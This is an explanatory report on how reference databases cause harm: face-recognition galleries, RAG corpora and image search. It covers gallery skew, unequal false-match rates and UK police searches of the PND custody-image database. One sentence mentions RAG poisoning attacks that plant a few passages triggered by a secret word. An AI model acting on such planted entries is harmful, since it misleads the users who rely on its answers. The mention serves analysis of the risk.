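# Harms from the reference database that an accurate model queries against

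## What is a reference database, and how can it cause harm?

A reference database is a collection of records that an AI system consults each time it answers a query. It may be a gallery of faces, an index of DNA profiles, a folder of company documents or a catalog of songs. The model that searches the collection is separate software, often supplied by a different organization. The records may be false, lopsided, out of date or missing, which can harm people even when the matching works as its developers intended.

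### How a lookup works

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes search engines and recommenders as doing the same task, which is to present items from a repository that help meet someone's need for information. Face recognition also fits this description, except that the need is to identify a person rather than to find items on a topic.

A query *q* arrives. A model *f* computes a score for each entry in the database *D*, high where the entry resembles the query or bears on it. The system sorts the entries, keeps the best *k* and passes them to whoever or whatever acts on them: a police officer, a shopper, a language model. Call that last step *g*. Then

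output = g(q, top-k of D under model f)

Biometric systems often apply a threshold instead of a fixed *k*, so they return every entry that scores above it and may return none. Police searches usually don't use a threshold. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an investigator's search returns a list of the most similar photographs whether or not the person is in the database, and a human reviewer has to reject the wrong ones.

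Biometric search is the oldest of the three families covered here. For example, a camera at a casino door photographs a guest, and a neural network turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. A short routine then compares this template with those of known card cheats. The stored collection is called the gallery, the people in it are said to be enrolled, and the guest's photograph is called the probe. Hardly any guests are enrolled. A search for someone who isn't enrolled is called a non-mated search, and any match it returns is false.

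In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes the final answer. An employee asks the company chatbot how many days of leave she has; a component called the retriever fetches a few passages from the staff handbook, and the model answers with those passages in front of it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method with a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. In one version of their system the probability of an answer *y* is roughly

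p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) · p(y | q, z)

where the sum runs over the top-k passages *z*. The first factor comes from the retriever and the second from the language model, so a passage sways the answer to the extent that it ranks high for the question.

The third family is recommendation and image search. Someone preparing slides types "engineer" and gets a page of photographs. A music app works similarly, but uses the listener's history instead of a typed query.

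Lewis and colleagues tested the effects of changing the database and the model separately. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked one trained system questions such as who is the president of Peru, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When they swapped the copies and left the model unchanged, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. In a separate test, they kept the newer Wikipedia and replaced the model's retriever with an older method that counts shared words. Exact answers on a standard set of factual questions dropped from 44% to about 32%.

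The database influences the output of *g* but does not fully determine it, because the language model also has its own knowledge. On the same question set, the system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it.

### How it differs from training data

Training data set a model's weights before anyone uses the system, and the finished model runs without them. The reference database, by contrast, is used at every query. Different people usually control the two. A face recognition developer trains the model in its own laboratory, and the National Academies note that the training images rarely come from the place where the model will run. The casino or police force decides whose photographs go into the gallery. The model's weights also stay fixed until someone retrains it, while the database changes in the meantime. Ekstrand and colleagues describe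 repositories that continuously add and drop items, such as news articles or products.

Information is easier to delete from a database than from a model's weights. An operator can remove a record from a database and rebuild the index, but nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in a model's weights and take it out, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). A developer can train a new model without the offending data, but this is very expensive and guarantees little about the output. For example, a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something very like him. *Non-Parametric Temporal Adaptation for Social Media Topic Classification* (2022) reports how long deletion takes in systems that sort tweets by topic. Removing tweets from a searchable database took minutes on an ordinary processor,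 while retraining a classifier without them took about a week on one graphics processor.

Engineers use databases in large part because they are easy to edit, but this also means that anyone who can correct a record in minutes can corrupt one just as quickly. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes updates to an external memory as explicit operations on the data, and changes to weights as more complex and resource-intensive. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) makes the same point, but notes that retrieval adds delay, lengthens inputs and requires storage.

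The same data can be used both for training and as a reference database. The tweets in that searchable store, for example, were also labeled training examples. Companies that run face recognition as a cloud service can train on their customers' galleries unless a contract forbids it, according to the National Academies. If they do, deleting a person's photograph from the gallery may still leave a trace of it in the model, which is far harder to remove.

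### Four kinds of fault

A database has composition skew when it over- or under-represents a group or viewpoint, and this can cause harm even when every record is correct. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) describes a face matcher that is equally reliable for women and men in one-to-one comparisons. It produces more false matches for women when they make up 90% of the gallery, because it more easily confuses strangers of the same sex. Whether a database is skewed depends on the baseline it is compared with. Ekstrand and colleagues ask whether pictures returned for "CEO" should reflect the heads of the Fortune 500, all chief executives or the general population, and they don't think the answer is obvious.

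Entry errors are faults in single records, such as a false statement, an outdated address, a blurred photograph, or an entry for someone who should never have been in the file. Sometimes the format of the record makes the error unavoidable. According to the same paper, as of 2020 an authority file used for data on book authors could not accurately store non-binary or multiple gender identities. A book search built on that file would misdescribe some authors even if it ranked their books well.

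Missing entries are harder to notice than bad ones because there is no record to find. In the 2000s, search engines under-indexed Chinese web pages, and no ranking method could show the missing pages. Ekstrand and colleagues imagine a doctor whose literature search returns only trials on patients unlike the doctor's own. They knew of no significant research on how often that happens.

In biometrics, a search for someone missing from the database tends to return the wrong person rather than no result. The National Academies call such searches the primary source of false matches. Their report describes a test in which researchers added a photograph of one adult sister to a database of 12 million unrelated faces, then searched with a photograph of the other sister. Every algorithm ranked the enrolled sister first. A higher threshold could have rejected the match, but it would not have helped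 with identical twins.

Planted entries are records that someone inserts to steer the results. An attacker can add them to a document collection that takes in web pages or customer uploads, without tampering with the model. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites attacks that alter fewer than 0.1% of the items in a collection, sometimes a single passage, and take effect when a secret trigger word appears in a query.

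A reference database can make a model's answers more or less biased, depending on what it contains. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that biased retrieval can skew the answers of a language model that shows little bias by itself. But *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026), which covers more than 13 types of bias, found that adding retrieved documents generally lowered the measured bias.

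### Who can be harmed

A false match always involves two people, and which of them is harmed depends on how the search is used. At a stadium gate or casino door, the person whose face is searched gets turned away for resembling someone on the list. A benefits office that searches for duplicate identities may delay an honest applicant's claim. In a criminal investigation, the probe shows an unknown suspect, so the risk shifts to the enrolled person, whose old photograph looks similar and who may not know that a search took place. False matches also occur with fingerprints. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) describes one between a lawyer in Oregon and an Algerian man living in France.

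A reference database of documents or catalog items can most obviously harm users, who get a wrong answer or never see the useful one. It can also harm the people who make catalog items. If a recommender never shows a song, its maker earns no money or reputation from it. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that makers have little control over this because they must wait for the system to bring them suitable users.

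Harm can also reach people who neither searched for nor supplied anything. The same survey describes a search results page with a row of photographs titled "Famous Cherokee Indians". Most of the celebrities pictured had no documented Cherokee ancestry or affiliation. The page probably did them little harm, but it misrepresented the Cherokee nation to everyone who saw it. According to the survey, the likely cause was missing information in the underlying database.

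### What "accurate" means

In this report, a model is accurate if it gives high scores to entries that match the query or are relevant to it, and low scores to the rest. If a language model writes the answer, the answer must also be faithful to the entries the model received. A model can be accurate in this sense even if the entries are false, incomplete or unfairly chosen.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in testing language models, scoring faithfulness to a supplied document separately from the ability to answer factual questions from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on faithfulness (62% to 36%) but lower on answering from memory (31% to 57%). A chatbot that repeats an obsolete leave policy to an employee passes a test of faithfulness but still misleads the employee.

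The National Academies report that the leading face recognition algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. That figure is for people who were in the database and were photographed under mostly ideal conditions. Accuracy depends on the stored images as well as the photo being searched, so a score that people attribute to the model alone measures the model together with a particular database.

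A toy example separates the database's effect from the model's. Suppose an image collection holds 100 photographs of engineers, 90 of men and 10 of women. A user types the neutral query "engineer", and the page shows ten pictures. The model recognizes every engineer, and the person's sex has no effect on the score. On average, the page will show nine men and one woman. About one such page in three will show no women at all, since the chance of drawing ten men in a row is 90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91, or roughly 0.33. Every picture is a correct result. If the collection instead held 50 men and 50 women, the same model would show five of each on average.

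If the model searches the first collection again but scores men a little higher, women rank lower and the average page shows fewer than one. Over many searches, a share of women near 10% means the model is passing on the collection's proportions, while a share well below 10% means it is adding its own bias. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measured real image searches and found both effects, which it treats as separate problems that coexist.

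Whether a nine-to-one ratio of men to women counts as a harm depends on the standard used. If one engineer in ten is a woman, the page matches the profession. Kong and colleagues reject that standard because a collection's proportions may reflect how someone gathered it, and they aim for equal numbers instead. A page of 30 would then need 15 women, but this collection has only ten.

Unlike in this example, harm in real cases usually comes from both the model and the database. The National Academies say that for some face recognition algorithms, false positive rates differ between demographic groups by as much as three orders of magnitude. This fault in the model combines with any imbalance in the gallery. The result of the sisters' test depended on both an algorithm that scored two similar faces as close and a database that held only one of them.

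An expert quoted in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues, 2021) says that more accurate algorithms help because they make fewer errors for every group. Greater accuracy does reduce false matches, but it does not help people whose records are out of date or should have been deleted, since a better matcher will find them more reliably.

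## How can the make-up of a database turn equal accuracy into unequal errors?

A face matcher that is equally reliable for both sexes can still produce more false matches for whichever sex makes up most of the gallery. Drozdowski and colleagues call this the watchlist imbalance effect. Each search compares one face with many in the gallery, and false matches are more likely between people of the same sex. People of the majority sex go through more of these same-sex comparisons.

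### From one comparison to a whole search

Suppose first that any two strangers are equally easy to confuse. Let P₁ be the false match rate (FMR), the chance that one comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. A search for someone who isn't enrolled compares the probe with N people. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − P₁. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid one with probability (1 − P₁)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

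P_N = 1 − (1 − P₁)^N

P_N is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. When P_N is small, it is close to N × P₁, so a gallery ten times larger gives about ten times as many false matches.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition algorithms, uses the example of a casino in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) to show how quickly small error rates add up. The casino keeps photographs of 500 known cheats and sets the false match rate (FMR) at one in a million. An honest visitor then has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff should expect about five false alarms.

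Now suppose the gallery holds Nx people from group x and Ny people from group y. Write P₁(x,x) for the false match rate between two members of group x, and P₁(x,y) for the rate between a member of x and a member of y. A search for someone from group x has to avoid a false match with both parts of the gallery, so

P_N(x) = 1 − (1 − P₁(x,x))^Nx · (1 − P₁(x,y))^Ny

Each additional group adds another factor of the same kind. The make-up of the gallery sets the exponents, and it matters only if the two rates differ. If strangers from different groups were as easy to confuse as strangers from the same group, the exponents would add up to N and the formula would reduce to the first one. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, experts widely believe that the two rates are equal for fingerprints and irises.

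### Why false matches tend to stay within a group

Some facial features, such as the shape of the nose, vary with sex and ancestry. A model that uses these features tends to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they are of the same sex and race.

In 2019, John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury found that a commercial face recognition algorithm gave higher similarity scores to different people who shared a sex and race, a pattern they named broad homogeneity. *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in five more algorithms. In the experiment, described in full in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, the researchers compared photographs of 333 volunteers with one another. False matches come from the highest scores between different people, so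 for each volunteer they looked at the score that only 1% of comparisons with other people exceeded. For all five algorithms, this score was higher when the other people shared the volunteer's sex and race. The comparison by group covered only Black and white volunteers, who made up most of the sample. An iris recognition algorithm, tested on the same people as a control, showed no such pattern.

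Sex and race accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the face scores and less than 2% of the variation in the iris scores. But a small shift in the highest scores can change the false match rate a lot, and a search makes thousands or millions of comparisons.

Howard and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the components that grouped people by sex and race. This weakened the pattern, but it also made true matches harder to separate from false ones. They point out that the best algorithm still separated them better after the change than any other algorithm had before it. Developers could perhaps avoid much of the effect by giving up some accuracy, although the researchers only recalculated finished scores and did not test a rebuilt algorithm.

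NIST finds that false matches are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely between people from different groups than between people in the same group. It grouped people by sex and by four regions of birth, and chose countries with little recent migration between continents. The difference could be smaller in a city where many people have mixed ancestry. The difference also varies with age. NIST reports significant rates of false matches between males and females aged about 12 to 20.

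### A worked example

A model might search a gallery of 100,000 people. It confuses two men once in a million comparisons, two women equally often, and a man with a woman once in ten million. A test that compared pairs of photographs would show that the model is equally accurate for both sexes.

If 90,000 of the enrolled people are men, a search for a man who isn't enrolled should produce 90,000 × 0.000001 + 10,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.091 false matches on average. A search for a woman should produce 0.019. The formula turns these averages into the chance of at least one false match:

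| Men and women in the gallery | FPIR for men | FPIR for women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 and 50,000 | 5.35% | 5.35% | 1.0 |
| 75,000 and 25,000 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 |
| 90,000 and 10,000 | 8.7% | 1.9% | 4.6 |

Skewing the gallery mostly moves errors from one group to the other. If the operator searches for equal numbers of men and women, the overall FPIR is about 5.3% with either the balanced gallery or the 90/10 one. The overall rate rises only when the searches are skewed in the same direction as the gallery. With the 90/10 gallery, it is 8.0% if nine in ten searches are also for men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* states more generally that a search magnifies differences in false match rates when the affected group appears in both the gallery and the searches.

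These rates describe the risk to the person searched for. The risk to an enrolled person depends on the number of searches, not on the size of the gallery. An enrolled man has a one in a million chance of matching any given male stranger, so his risk grows with the number of searches, especially searches for men. Even if the operator searches for men and women equally often, nine in ten false matches will be to enrolled men, because men make up nine in ten entries.

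The size of the gallery also changes the ratio. If the gallery held 10 million people in the same proportions, nearly every search for a man would return a false match, as would 85% of searches for women. The ratio would fall to about 1.2, but only because false matches would be so common that the system would be useless for both.

### What happened with real faces

Drozdowski and colleagues checked the formula on MORPH, a research collection of police booking photographs. They kept about 13,000 people whose pictures roughly met passport standards, and removed twins, duplicates and mislabeled images. They used ArcFace, an open-source face recognition model, to search balanced galleries and galleries in which one sex made up 75% or 90% of the people.

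Unlike the model in the worked example, ArcFace was not equally accurate for women and men. Its false match rate was almost four times higher between two women than between two men, and false matches between a woman and a man were about ten times rarer than those between two people of the same sex. Women therefore had the higher FPIR with a balanced gallery, and a mostly female gallery made the gap much wider. With a 75% male gallery, the two rates were nearly identical, and with a 90% male gallery, men had more false matches than women.

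The turning point comes where the two effects cancel. If women's false match rate is four times men's, and false matches between the sexes are rare enough to ignore, this happens when men outnumber women four to one, making up 80% of the gallery. That share lies between those of the two mostly male galleries in the experiment.

The formula somewhat overestimated the FPIR, but it predicted the ratio between women and men very closely. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from one model, one collection of photographs and one division into two groups. The result also shows that adding men to a gallery can hide a model's weakness on women, since the equal rates at 75% male came from two separate problems that happened to offset each other.

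### How much of the inequality comes from the gallery?

Even if false matches never crossed between groups, a 90/10 gallery alone could make one group's FPIR at most nine times the other's. Differences in the model's error rates between groups can be far larger. In a toy example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the model confuses two women a hundred times more often than two men. The FPIR is about 18% for women and 0.8% for men, even though women are the minority in the gallery.

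In a NIST test, both the model and the gallery contributed to unequal errors. The gallery contains about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST deliberately left it unbalanced, as working galleries usually are, and the largest of its eight groups is nearly nine times the size of the smallest. For one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women (94,115 compared with 27,994). NIST estimates the underlying false match rate by dividing each FPIR by the number enrolled, and by this estimate the rate for East Asian women was still about 60 times as high. The model was therefore responsible for most of the inequality, and the gallery roughly tripled it.

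By contrast, the gallery's make-up narrowed the gap for West African women. In a result that NIST highlights, their FPIR was about 19 times that of East European women, although the gallery held only 10,675 West African women. The same division gives a difference of about 50 times. If an operator enrolled more West African women, false matches for that group would rise without any change to the model. In other results, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of East European women.

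NIST warns that the false positive identification rates (FPIRs) in its table don't apply to other galleries, so such a table is of limited use for certifying a deployed system. It is useful for comparing algorithms on this one gallery and for showing that an algorithm treats groups unequally.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats the comparisons in a search as independent, but they all use the same probe. A blurred photograph or a very typical face may resemble many enrolled people, while another probe resembles nobody. False matches are then concentrated in a few searches, so fewer searches contain any. If all the risk in the worked example came from one probe in ten, with the average false match rates unchanged, the FPIR with the 90/10 gallery would fall from 8.7% to 6.0% for men and from 1.9% to 1.7% for women. The inequality would shrink but not disappear. Such clustering is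 a plausible reason why the formula overstated the rates for ArcFace.

Some algorithms depart further from the formula. In a plain search, each score depends only on the two photographs being compared. Some developers adjust the scores using the whole gallery, and others arrange the gallery into a graph so that the system compares the probe with only some entries. NIST says that a significant minority of search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons. Some of these keep the FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, which also reduces the differences between groups.

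ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, from a technology policy think tank in Washington, defends the technology by pointing out that NIST's 2019 tests found some highly accurate algorithms with "undetectable" differences in false positives when searching a gallery. The results for those algorithms show that unequal errors aren't inevitable, but they don't show how a gallery with unequal group sizes affects errors. In the experiments on race and sex in NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the testers filled each gallery with equal numbers from two groups, such as 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, to remove any effect of imbalance. They said that they weren't trying to copy a real operation. An operator would have to test a score-adjusting algorithm on a 90/10 gallery to find out whether it also cancels the effect of that imbalance.

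A stricter threshold helps with any algorithm. Suppose the operator of the 90/10 gallery raises the threshold until every false match rate falls a hundredfold. The FPIR drops to about 0.09% for men and 0.02% for women. Men still have nearly five times as many false matches, but 10,000 non-mated searches for each sex now produce about nine for men and two for women, down from 870 and 188. An expert quoted by Rathgeb and colleagues similarly distinguishes unequal performance from unequal outcomes, noting that scores can differ between groups without affecting anyone if they all stay far below the threshold.

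How reassuring these rates are depends on the number of people searched and the size of the gallery. At a stadium that admits 50,000 men, an FPIR of 0.09% still means about 45 false matches. If the gallery grows from 100,000 to 10 million people, the rates return to 8.7% and 1.9% despite the stricter threshold. Raising the threshold again would lower them, but each increase also makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find.

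### Searches without a threshold

Without a threshold, as in most police searches, every non-mated search returns wrong candidates. The FPIR is therefore 100% for every group, so there is no difference between groups for the formula to predict. The make-up of the gallery still matters in two ways, which can have opposite effects.

The make-up of a database affects how often each group's searches are non-mated, meaning that the person in the photograph isn't enrolled. If few women are enrolled, a woman in a crime scene photograph is less likely to be among them, and if she isn't, the search will return only innocent people. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, say that nobody can compare false positives across groups in real operations without knowing how often each group's searches are non-mated.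 Investigators usually can't tell whether a single search is non-mated. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), which uses galleries of booking photographs of Black men that vary in the number of people and the number of pictures of each, reports that agreement on the top-ranked identity is a more accurate sign of enrollment than a high score.

The other factor is how closely the wrong candidates resemble the probe. A larger gallery contains closer lookalikes. In another part of its 2019 report, NIST searched galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people and noted that wrong candidates tend to get higher scores in larger galleries. The effect depends mainly on how many people in the gallery belong to the probe's own group. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) explains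 that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

Even when the right person is in the gallery, a lookalike can score higher. Bhatta and colleagues measured how far apart the scores of correct entries and the highest-scoring wrong entries were, using ArcFace and two other open-source models. In the original MORPH gallery, which held about twice as many Black women as white women, ArcFace separated these scores less well for Black women (6.93 versus 7.28, where higher is better). When the researchers gave every group the same number of people and one enrolled photograph per person, the values for Black and white women became almost equal, at 6.82 and 6.84, but remained well below those for Black and white men, at 9.55 and 8.43.

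Argueta and colleagues tested how closer lookalikes affect human judgment. They built galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photographs, all of Black men, to vary the size while keeping the demographic group constant. For each of eight target men, they searched the galleries with ArcFace, excluded the man's own pictures and took the top-ranked stranger. On a scale where identical images score 1, the stranger's average similarity to the target was 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest.

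The researchers then recruited 104 students to act as witnesses. The students sorted photographs of a target until they could recognize him, took a short break and viewed a lineup of six faces one at a time. In most lineups, the top-ranked stranger replaced the target. Students wrongly picked that stranger in 8.2% of lineups with the smallest gallery, 8.7% with the middle one and 20.2% with the largest. The share who correctly said the target was absent fell from about 60% to 37.5%. Those who picked someone were also more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, although not significantly more than with the smallest.

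The result fits the theory, but the error rate did not rise steadily with gallery size. Going from 500 to 5,000 photographs made almost no difference to the students' choices, and the jump came with the largest gallery. That gallery came from a later version of the dataset, so more than its size may have changed. The experiment also used only eight targets, and sorting photographs at a table is a poor substitute for witnessing a crime. Police databases can hold tens of millions of photographs, and the experiment cannot show how much further the error rate would rise at that size.

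## What happens when police search a database of arrest photographs?

The UK Police National Database (PND) holds more than 19 million custody images, which are police photographs of people they have detained. Police forces search it with face recognition about 25,000 times a month. An independent laboratory has tested the matching software and several watchdogs have examined the records, so many of the problems can be traced to either the model or the database.

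### What the database holds

The government created the Police National Database (PND) after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002 led to a public inquiry, which called for a national police intelligence system. The PND went live in 2011 and gained face search in 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. All 43 forces in England and Wales contribute to it, as do those in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

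To run a search, a trained operator uploads a probe image, often a still from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. An algorithm from the German company Cognitec returns the custody images that most resemble it. The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who also reviews it. Under police guidance, a match counts as intelligence rather than evidence, so officers are supposed to corroborate it before they act.

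The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) reports that a search returns at most 50 results. Police Scotland tells its operators to ignore the similarity scores and trust their own judgment, so that they don't just defer to the software. Some candidates look nothing like the probe. In the review's example, the probe shows an older, bald white man, and the software might suggest a young Black woman with a full head of hair.

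Only about 16 million of the images are searchable according to the commissioner, or over 16.5 million according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. Many are repeat photographs of the same people, and nobody knows how many different people the database covers.

### Photographs that police should have deleted

In 2012 the High Court ruled in the RMC case that police were keeping custody images unlawfully. The court objected that police treated people without a conviction the same as convicted people, and that keeping the images for six years was disproportionate, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*.

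Police forces continued to hold and use the images. The Scottish commissioner says the PND contains "hundreds of thousands" of illegally retained photographs. Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, estimated in February 2023 that there were probably several million. The large gap between these two official estimates suggests that nobody has sorted the lawful records from the unlawful ones.

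The Home Office told Sampson that it couldn't carry out the deletions because the PND can't delete records in bulk. Police chiefs and the Home Office started a national program on retention in October 2023. Three years later, the police inspectorate for England and Wales still found images that forces should have deleted, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage of the inspection.

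Police Scotland deletes the photographs of people who are acquitted and have no earlier convictions. But its officers search the English and Welsh records, so they can get a match to someone whose photograph their own force would have deleted.

When police arrest someone by mistake and keep the photograph, that person is a possible match in about 300,000 searches a year. Deleting the photograph prevents any later search from returning that person.

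### Photographs too poor to search

In Scotland, a software fault made some custody images from 2019 to 2024 smaller than the recommended minimum of 20 kilobytes, and further compression left them unfit for face search. The commissioner says this affects a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images and worries that it could let crimes go undetected.

These gaps also put other people at risk. Suppose a burglar's photograph is unsearchable. A search for the burglar is then non-mated, and every candidate it returns is innocent of that burglary. The police have the burglar's photograph on file, so an investigator may reasonably expect the search to find it.

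Police Scotland made 3,813 face searches of the PND in 2023–24, and the commissioner found evidence of 57 positive matches, or 1.5%. The unsearchable photographs, blurred probe images, and offenders whom police had never arrested may each account for part of this low rate. Police Scotland kept no figures on how many matches proved right or wrong, so it can't say how much each contributed.

In 2017 Paul Wiles, then the biometrics commissioner, warned that the uneven quality of photographs across police forces created a risk of "false intelligence or wrongful allegations", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

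### A test with a balanced gallery

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec algorithm, and *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and the rest police cadets, to search a gallery of about 180,000 images. Nearly all the gallery images were real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police. The gallery held about 30,000 images for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

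The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 non-mated searches. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. When the testers applied a threshold, the results depended heavily on where they set it:

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
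| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match about one time in 10. The rate was about one in 250 for Black men and one in 2,500 for white people. The average for all Black people therefore doesn't show the very large difference between the sexes.

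A stricter threshold removes these false matches but misses more enrolled people, and the misses are also uneven across racial groups. At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm found 98% of enrolled Asian people, 91% of enrolled white people and 87% of enrolled Black people.

The gallery held equal numbers from each group, so the gaps in false matches come from the model, not from the gallery's make-up. The exact size of the gaps is less certain, since only 60 of the volunteers were Black women and the 9.9% figure has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The probes were also much better than most crime scene images, with sharp focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes.

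### Would the real gallery give the same result?

Because the design is balanced, it isolates the model's contribution but can't measure the effect of the real gallery, which is far from balanced. In the 2021/22 arrest numbers in the laboratory's report, White men made up 69% of arrests across the same six groups and Black women made up 1%.

At a threshold of 0.75, the FPIR was 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for white men. If the gallery still held 180,000 images but was filled in proportion to arrests, it would include about 1,800 Black women instead of 30,000, and about 125,000 white men. By a rough calculation, which assumes that people are falsely matched only to others in their own group, the FPIR would fall to about 3% for Black women and rise to about 6.5% for white men, reversing the order with no change to the model.

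This doesn't mean that Black women fare well in PND searches. Some false matches cross between groups, and arrests in one period are only a guide to who is in the database. More importantly, the FPIR doesn't measure the risk to an enrolled person. An enrolled Black woman is still about 30 times as likely to be falsely matched in each search for another Black woman as an enrolled white man is in each search for another white man.

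How often she is at risk therefore depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this by reweighting its non-mated searches, first with equal numbers of probes from each group and then with probes in proportion to arrests. It left the gallery balanced. With a threshold of 0.7, the top-ranked false matches fell on the six groups as follows:

| Group | Share of false matches, equal probes | Share of arrests | Share of false matches, probes as in arrests |
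|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

When the demographic mix of the probe photos matches that of arrests, Black women's share drops from 37% to 9% and white men's share rises from 4% to 29%. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect fairness more than algorithmic bias does.

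White men and Asian men would have almost the same number of false matches, but the bias remains because white men would be the subject of nearly ten times as many searches. With equal numbers of images from each group in the gallery, an enrolled Asian man would be about as likely to appear wrongly as an enrolled white man. Arrests are also a doubtful stand-in for the searches that an unbiased police force would make, because they partly reflect whom officers choose to stop.

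Applying a threshold also changes each group's share of the wrong candidates. With equal probes and no threshold, each group supplied between 13% and 20% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, which is close to an even split. A threshold removes most wrong candidates from every group, but the highest-scoring ones remain, and the model's bias is strongest among those.

### From 180,000 images to 19 million

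The PND is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. If comparisons are independent, an FPIR of 0.2% with 180,000 images becomes

1 − (1 − 0.002)^(19,000,000 / 180,000) ≈ 19%

with 19 million. On this estimate, a threshold that looks almost free of error in the laboratory would give a false match in nearly one non-mated search in five.

The 19% figure illustrates the scale of the problem but isn't a forecast. The 0.2% rate reflects only about eight false matches. Using the 16 million searchable images instead of all 19 million lowers the result to 16%. The real gallery also has a different mix of people and many repeat photographs, which tend to concentrate false matches in fewer searches.

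There were no false matches in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9, but this result is also uncertain. A true rate of 0.08% would produce it by chance about one time in twenty, and in a database the size of the PND, that rate would rise to about 8%. The searches used several photographs of each volunteer, which adds to the uncertainty.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision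 a month later.

The forces had a reasonable argument that a search that returns nobody gives an investigator nothing to work with, while a false lead does little harm if an officer checks and discards it. Home Office tests in 2022 found that an update to the algorithm had increased correct matches sevenfold. Police also use face search to identify missing or dead people, according to the government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The Home Office says in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. Scotland's commissioner found that face searches play little part in most investigations but can be very valuable in some serious cases.

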